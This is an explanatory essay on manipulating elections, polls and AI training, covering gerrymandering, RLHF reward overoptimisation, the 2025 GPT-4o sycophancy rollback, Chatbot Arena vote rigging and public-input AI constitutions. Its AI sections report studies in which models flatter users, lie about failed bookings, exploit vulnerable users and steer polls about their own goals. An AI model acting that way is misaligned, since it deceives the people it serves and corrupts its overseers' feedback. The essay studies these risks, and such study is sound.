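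The number of possible district maps grows very quickly with the number of areas to be divided. There are 4,006 ways to divide a five-by-five grid into five connected districts of five squares, and more than 700 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid into nine districts of nine. A state has thousands of precincts, the small areas for which officials report votes. Finding the best map for a party is NP-hard in general, but the party only needs a good one. A program can start with any legal map, move precincts between neighbouring districts, and keep each change that would have won the party more seats in past elections.

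In 2016, North Carolina's Republican legislators openly set out to win 10 of the state's 13 seats in the US House of Representatives. Their consultant drew a map using past election results, and Republicans won 10 seats that November with 53% of the vote.

An election result can be uneven even if nobody rigged the map. Republicans regularly win about a third of the presidential vote in Massachusetts but have not won any of its House seats since 1994. Mathematicians found that in some past elections, Republican voters were spread so evenly across the state that no possible map would have contained a single Republican-majority district.

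To separate the effects of geography from those of the mapmaker, researchers compare the real map with an ensemble, a large collection of maps that a computer draws at random under the same legal rules. One common method works as follows:

1. Start with a legal map.
2. Merge two neighbouring districts, then split the combined area at random into two connected districts with equal populations.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, saving maps along the way.
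4. Apply the same past votes to every saved map and count the seats each party would have won.
5. See how many of the random maps favour the party as strongly as the real one does.

When opponents of North Carolina's map went to court, one of their experts produced 3,000 maps that followed the legislature's criteria, except for its partisan aim. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under every one of these maps than under the real one, and three or four more under 77% of them.

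The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in that case, *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), that federal courts cannot decide whether a map favours a party too much. The majority said that the Constitution gives judges no standard for how much partisanship is too much, though it did not find the map fair. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent relied heavily on the random maps and argued that they provided such a standard.

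State courts have sometimes used this evidence. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court cited simulated maps when it struck down the state's congressional map in 2018. North Carolina's Supreme Court rejected a new Republican map in 2022, then reversed itself in 2023 after an election changed the court's majority. The legislature drew another map, and Republicans went from 7 of the state's 14 seats to 10 in 2024. In 2025, Texas adopted a map meant to add five Republican seats, and California's voters approved one meant to add five Democratic seats.

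Legislators who draw maps still have the advantage in most states, even though their opponents can use equally good software, because they choose the map and can usually use it while a lawsuit is under way. They can also run the ensemble test before publishing a map. Suppose that 50% of random maps give a party seven seats or fewer, 35% give it eight, 12% give it nine and 3% give it ten. If courts rejected only maps more favourable than 95% of the random ones, the party could not take ten seats but could safely take nine. The test would limit how much the party gained from drawing the map, but it would not make the map neutral.

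### What a manipulator has to know

A voter who wants to rank the candidates strategically needs to know how everyone else is about to vote, whereas someone drawing districts can usually rely on how each precinct voted last time. Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the manipulator already had this information, so that a rule that was hard to manipulate even then would also be hard to manipulate in practice. But more computing power does not give a manipulator this information, and most people rely on polls for it.

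In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much a manipulator can do with the kind of information polls provide. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, each to cast one voter's ballot in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received that voter's preferences and a summary of everyone else's, such as the number of first choices for each candidate, and learned which ranking to submit under one of eight voting rules.

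The Borda count was easy to manipulate even with limited information. Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, was much more resistant. A manipulator who knew every ballot could still often exploit it, so missing information protected the election more than the difficulty of the calculation did. Minimax and split cycle, two rules based on head-to-head contests between candidates, were the hardest to manipulate overall.

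The success of manipulation also depended on the type of poll. With six candidates, knowing only how many voters ranked each candidate first, which is what most election polls report, helped little except under the rule that elects the candidate with the most first choices. Knowing who would win each head-to-head contest helped much more. In two of the three models of how people vote, the larger networks could use this information to manipulate to their advantage under all eight rules. Publishing every head-to-head result therefore informs the public better but also helps manipulators.

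These results apply to committees and boards. One vote almost never changes a large election, and polls are not precise enough to show when it would, since a margin of error of 2.5 points is 25,000 votes in an electorate of a million. Large groups of voters can still act on a rough estimate, and many do when they abandon a favourite who seems unable to win.

A forger can exploit voters' habit of abandoning candidates who trail in the polls. Suppose 35% of voters prefer A, then B, then C; 25% prefer B, then A, then C; and 40% want C. Each person votes for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone votes for their favourite, C wins with 40%. An accurate poll would show B in third place, and if B's supporters switched to A, A would win with 60%. If a forged poll swaps the figures for A and B, A's supporters have a reason to switch to B, and if they do, B wins with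 60%. The forger needs hardly any computing power and does not have to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

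## AI systems trained and ranked by human approval

Manipulating a poll takes special effort from forgers and campaigns, but AI developers routinely do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings. The ratings are in effect a poll on how good a chatbot's answers are, and training changes the chatbot in whatever way raises them. The chatbot may learn to give better answers, or it may learn to get good ratings for bad ones. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

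### From ratings to an updated model

A language model first learns to predict text, and then usually to imitate examples of good answers. Training on human feedback comes next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
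3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores in the second step usually follow a formula that also ranks chess players:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%.

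Developers need a reward model because the third step produces far more answers than people could read. The reward model predicts how raters would vote, based on a sample of their past votes. Its predictions are least reliable for answers unlike any that people rated, so developers usually subtract a penalty from its score that grows as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the old model's, averaged over the new model's answers.

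A reward model can also pick up accidental patterns in the ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of one that learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. A chatbot trained with it would get higher scores by apologising, even when it had done nothing wrong.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer pushes this process too far. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, as they would have on people's, and used these smaller models as proxies.

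The researchers then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model itself, as in the third step above. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

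Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, from which we can calculate the number of answers, n, for each value of d.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
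| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better than the one with the highest score out of 6, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain at all. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the answers were still improving.

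Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with a gentler decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 and returns to its starting level at d = 7.4. These values of α and β are invented, but the shape of the curve comes from experiments. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

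Luck explains part of the gap between the two scores. The answer with the highest proxy score is often one that the proxy happens to overrate, and this effect grows with the number of answers. In simple cases, though, luck would only slow the improvement in quality. For quality to fall, the reward model must score unfamiliar answers wrongly. If longer answers were usually better among those that people rated, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

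In these experiments, the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as for one with 1.2 billion, and their true scores peaked at nearly the same divergence. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, so the quality of the measurement mattered more than the strength of the model being optimised. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

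### What later work found

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes. Wolf and colleagues repeated the three steps four times, collecting new comparisons of the updated model's answers in each round. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, especially when the researchers kept the comparisons from earlier rounds. With most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method they tried. The models were very small, and a larger model again stood in for human raters.

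More ratings help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a developer can gain from M comparisons, however cleverly it uses them:

largest gain in quality ∝ √(log M)

Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The formula fitted the experiments well, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models, and both curves flatten quickly.

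In all these experiments one model stood in for the public, so whatever that model preferred was good by definition. Real people may approve of answers that are bad for them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a finished system against fresh human judgements, among other tests. OpenAI collected such judgements before its April 2025 update, and they were favourable.

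### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The new version of ChatGPT praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear.

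In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

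Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

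The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model trained to get a thumbs-up should also get one from other users. Similarly, polls that draw on the same contaminated panel agree with one another because they share its errors.

The problem was that OpenAI wanted to know whether an answer had helped people, but a click shows whether they liked it when they read it. Nobody had faked any ratings, and the clicks probably recorded accurately what people liked.

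By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI wants to know, but it takes longer to measure, and a model could learn to influence it too.

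### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on ratings could produce a model that misbehaves only with the people who reward it for doing so, which would be harder to notice than a model that flatters everyone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, in four settings where it talked to users about personal problems, booked travel, advised people who were considering something harmful, and discussed politics. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

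Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users to take drugs and agreed with extreme political opinions. When the booking system failed, it told users that their booking had gone through.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made most users sensible and left only a few who would rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. It could tell them apart by notes on each user's character, such as a remark that someone was easily persuaded. The result was the same when the researchers left out any statement that these users were gullible.

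Training on user ratings favours giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one point. Encouraging everyone would cut the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. The gain is tiny, but training reinforces whatever scores higher with each kind of user, and nothing counteracts this.

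Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. An average over all users would also reveal little, since 98% of them got good advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem smaller than it was.
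- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human users. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared real and simulated users, found that the simulated ones were more eager to please from the start and responded differently as a conversation went on. Real people might therefore be harder for a model to win over. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment with human raters in which training on feedback taught models to mislead people about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

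Developers get some protection by using paid raters. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a chatbot that learns from its own users has access to what each of them has written, and may also have access to earlier conversations.

### Newer and larger models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the earlier study. Half of the users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

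| Setting | How the model could recognise vulnerable users | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot therapist | notes on their character | larger models exploited them less |
| General advice | a writing style that sought approval | larger models exploited them more |
| Political questions | how firmly they held their views | larger models exploited them more |

The researchers gradually changed the second setting to resemble the first, to find out why the two had given opposite results. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also added the notes and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models thus seem better at heeding an explicit reason for caution, but also better at spotting a subtle weakness.

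Safety training made a clear difference. Two models without it exploited the therapist's vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, despite being several times larger. Most safety tests did not predict which models would learn to exploit people. All 11 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, so the study does not show how today's best models would respond to the same training.

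*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) did include recent models, but it gave them a goal in their instructions instead of training them on ratings. The study set up 15 models as companies' customer-service assistants, with instructions, hidden from customers, to promote an option the models would not normally recommend. In one example, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the model cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

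Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies. The study shows that most of these models can exploit a person's weaknesses when asked. It does not show that training on ratings would teach them to do so unasked, and the exception suggests that developers can prevent this behavior.

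Users can also manipulate a model through the ratings they give it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model give false information to everyone.

### Chatbot Arena, a public vote on AI models

Ratings also affect which models the public hears about, because developers advertise high positions on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site opened in May 2023 and has collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

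Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could keep disappointing scores private. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

A developer that publishes only its best score benefits from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from random error.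 With a margin of 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the same paper they gave about 50 points for twenty. LMArena replied that such figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

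New votes remove the effect of luck, but a company still benefits from learning what Arena's visitors like. If it tests 27 different versions, it can release the one they like best. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best models, but that is true only to the extent that visitors' votes reflect quality. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Arena, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI model had judged that test, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

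In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison complained that this ignored the main point, which was that companies could try dozens of versions, release one, and hide the scores of the rest.

The site has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But companies can still test several versions of a model privately, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published.

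An outsider can attack the votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this using 1.7 million past votes, not the live site. An attacker who voted for one model whenever it came up would need more than 10,000 votes to raise it by one place, because each model appears in only about 1% of contests. A more efficient strategy needed only hundreds. Five hundred votes would be 0.03% of the total, a much smaller share than the 1% of fake respondents that would reverse a 1-point lead in an opt-in poll. Many models have nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can move one past several others. Min and colleagues warned the site's operators in September 2024. They also tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed.

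### Fast ratings and slow elections

Someone trying to manipulate an election gets far less feedback than a developer training a chatbot. An election provides only one result every few years, and polls need large samples to detect small effects. In the best-of-n example, quality peaked when the model chose among 147 answers, which a reward model can score in minutes. A campaign choosing among 147 messages by polling people who had seen them would need about 19,000 respondents per message, or 2.8 million in total, to tell apart two messages whose effects differ by 1 percentage point.

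A campaign can speed this up by training a reward model to predict what will persuade people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But a campaign can over-optimise just as a developer can, and if it searches too hard, it will pick messages that score well with the reward model but do little to persuade real voters. A more capable AI system could write more messages, but it would still need real people's reactions to find out which ones worked. Each additional reaction would improve the predictions less than the one before.

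Slow feedback also makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o within two days and reversed the update about a day later, whereas voters who regret their choice usually have to wait for the next election.

The experience with chatbots applies most directly to continuous online polls that feed straight into decisions. Suppose a developer had its chatbot ask users which rules it should follow, then trained it on their replies. The process would be riggable, meaning that the chatbot could steer the result, because it would be talking to the respondents right up until they answered.

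## Letting public opinion set the rules for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave and turned the answers into proposed rules. Neither company promised to follow the results. If one did, its poll would become a governance input, a measurement of opinion that a government, company or AI system is committed to act on. Anyone who wanted different rules would then have a reason to manipulate the poll, and so might an AI system that had to obey the result.

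### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of written principles. During training, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a given principle. Anthropic's employees put together the original list. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment to see which principles the American public would choose.

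A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because participants in a trial run without this filter had sent in confused, off-topic statements. The exercise then worked as follows:

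1. The organisers posted 21 example statements on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. Seven were based on Anthropic's own principles.
2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, repetitive, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
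4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
5. Researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

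In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the exercise, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues chose this score to protect small groups from the majority. Suppose 95% of the larger group, which has three-quarters of the participants, agree with a statement, but only 60% of the smaller group do. Overall, 86% of participants agree, but the statement scores 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included.

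The same formula would make it easy for an attacker to block a statement. Suppose 100 people from each group vote on a statement and 90 in each agree, giving it a score of 0.81. Thirteen fake participants who usually vote like one of the groups, but reject this statement, would push the score below the cut-off. The attacker would need more than 160 fake participants to deprive the statement of a simple majority.

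About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The organisers left out a statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights and another putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

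Anthropic kept the final say over its products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the exercise led to one new principle, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third were in the United States.

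Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. The AI model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

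The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. Its agreement with participants may be partly due to that earlier training rather than to the text matching their views.

OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether the wording would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

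The company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It considered risks that the survey had not asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. It also says that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy. These precautions are sensible, but they make the survey advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives such exercises a grander purpose, to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

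From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook made the changes anyway, because turnout was far below the threshold of about 300 million. A much lower threshold would have given power to the few who voted, but also to anyone who could create several hundred thousand accounts.

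Nobody appears to have attacked either AI company's exercise. This is weak evidence that a binding version would be safe, because an attacker had little to gain from changing results that the companies could ignore.

### Can a poll judge its own manipulation?

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines proposals to make AI systems follow the combined values of society. Any such system needs rules on standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). People can manipulate the outcome when they design these rules or when the system is in use.

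| | Manipulation in the design | Manipulation in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | count only allies | keep rivals from taking part, or kill them |
| Measurement | ask loaded questions | spread propaganda, force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | gerrymander | none, since Baum treats this as part of the design |

GCRI, the institute Baum directs, reproduces the ballot from Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on annexing Austria, on which the circle for "yes" was much larger than the one for "no". Baum also considers a future in which AI systems can vote, so someone could create millions of voters by copying software.

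Honest designers face the same decisions. Anthropic decided whose opinions counted when it excluded people unfamiliar with AI, and OpenAI decided what to measure when it chose the prompts. Such choices can greatly change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human ratings of AI systems. Excluding raters who gave inconsistent answers reversed the majority's judgment about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A designer could defend either keeping or excluding these raters, and could secretly choose whichever option gave the preferred result.

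Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the result in the direction someone wants, including good ones such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's right to vote. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that they cannot derive this standard from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

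Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 100 teenagers and must decide whether teenagers can vote. If 480 adults and 95 teenagers are in favour, an adults-only vote rejects the idea with 48% support, while a vote of everyone approves it with 52%. Each result supports the choice of electorate that produced it. Holding another vote to choose the electorate would raise the same problem.

But the argument does not apply equally to every decision. If both electorates would ban fake accounts, the town can use either vote to justify the ban. More generally, people can use a poll to decide whether a kind of manipulation should be allowed when every reasonable way of running the poll gives the same answer.

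Voters can also correct who is allowed to vote. New York's voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage in 1915 and approved it in 1917. But anyone who thinks the 1915 result was wrong needs a reason other than how people voted.

Baum accepts that an existing democratic process can provide part of the standard. For example, a parliament can outlaw bribing poll respondents, and a court can enforce the law. This works well in practice, but the law depends on earlier decisions about who could elect the parliament. Where no democratic law exists, the standard has to come from elsewhere. If an AI system were told to follow the values of everyone now alive, then after a massacre it would follow only the survivors' values.

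### An AI system that gains by changing the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their goal while already acting on it. It calls the learning process riggable if the system's actions can change the goal it will learn on average. It calls the process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the system cannot affect, so the system's actions can help it discover its goal but cannot change it.

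Suppose a city has an AI system manage its transport budget and tells it to pursue whichever goal wins a residents' poll, faster buses or cleaner air. Speeding up the buses is easy, so the system would score 10 points on that goal but only 1 on cleaner air. Without interference, residents have a 30% chance of choosing buses. The system can raise this to 80% by sending them slanted information, which lowers its score by 1 point whichever goal wins.

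| | Chance that buses win | Score if buses win | Score if clean air wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves residents alone | 30% | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Sends slanted information | 80% | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |

A system that maximises its expected score will send the slanted information, even though this leaves it a point worse off under either goal. It has no objection to clean air and would obey the poll whatever the result. More generally, manipulation pays if

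change in the chance of the easier goal × difference in score > cost of the manipulation

Here the left side is 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, and the cost is 1.

An AI system may also avoid asking for people's views. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, an agent could collect money, worth 10 points if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it was medicine. It was supposed to ask a parent which career was right, and both parents would have said medicine. Until it asked, the agent treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money without asking and counted this as 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 when judged by the career its parents would have chosen. An AI system that can follow its old rules until the next poll might similarly try to delay the poll.

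Preventing the system from changing the average result is not enough. Suppose a coin decides which side a chess program plays, and the program gets a reward if that side wins. If it can arrange beforehand to get the reward when the other side wins, white and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded colour, but the program now has to lose, which is much easier.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to give the system the goal that people would have chosen if nobody had switched it on. The system then cannot change its goal by giving people slanted information, because the goal depends on what they would have chosen without the system. However, someone has to work out the result of a poll that never took place. The city could instead hold the poll before switching the system on, but the result would gradually go out of date. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that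 people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. A public that wants to keep revising the rules therefore has to accept some risk of rigging.

### When people's preferences really change

An AI system could also change what people want, so that a later poll accurately records preferences the system created. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories has a higher total score after three rounds. Bob is then truly satisfied, though at the start he would have been horrified by this outcome.

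Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve. Each has a cost.

| What the system should serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| People's preferences at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | ignores what they objected to at the start |
| Their preferences at the start | may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
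| The preferences they would have had without the system | gives up on helping people improve their views |
| Their preferences at each moment, without changing how these develop | may leave the system little it can do |
| Their immediate reaction only | still rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences judged to be correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible set, by doing only what is no worse than inaction under all of them | may allow nothing except inaction |

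Unlike a poll taken before a chatbot's release, a poll taken after a year of use reflects any changes the chatbot caused in people's preferences. A developer could estimate those changes by withholding the chatbot from a random group and polling them too. But this would deny some people a useful product, and they could still pick up the chatbot's views from friends and the news.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

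### Raters who misreport their views

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who rate an AI system's answers can have a reason to misreport their views once they understand how the developer combines the ratings. It recommends treating collecting ratings as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people do best by being honest.

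*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. The rater pretends to care strongly about something that matters to nobody. Suppose everyone else prefers detailed answers, and the only answers that end with a proverb are short. A rater who wants short answers can get them by claiming to love proverbs, because nobody else has a view on proverbs and so no other ratings counteract the claim.

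A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible system. One such method always follows the same rater's preferences, so with ten raters it satisfies only one if the other nine want the opposite.

They propose a compromise. The developer estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, such as its length or politeness, and takes the median for each feature. The developer also allows for errors in these estimates by choosing the system that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. With d features and n ratings from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). If raters are honest, the loss in quality is at most about

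constant × √(d/k) + constant × k × √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many raters, each would have to supply a hundred times as many ratings. This is an upper limit, so fewer might be enough in practice. The guarantee also requires that the developer can adjust every feature independently, which is often impossible. For example, more detailed answers are usually longer.

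Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic. They also assume that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, but they count only which answer a person prefers and not how strongly, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Raters do best by answering honestly if the developer settles each question by a separate vote, or picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice.

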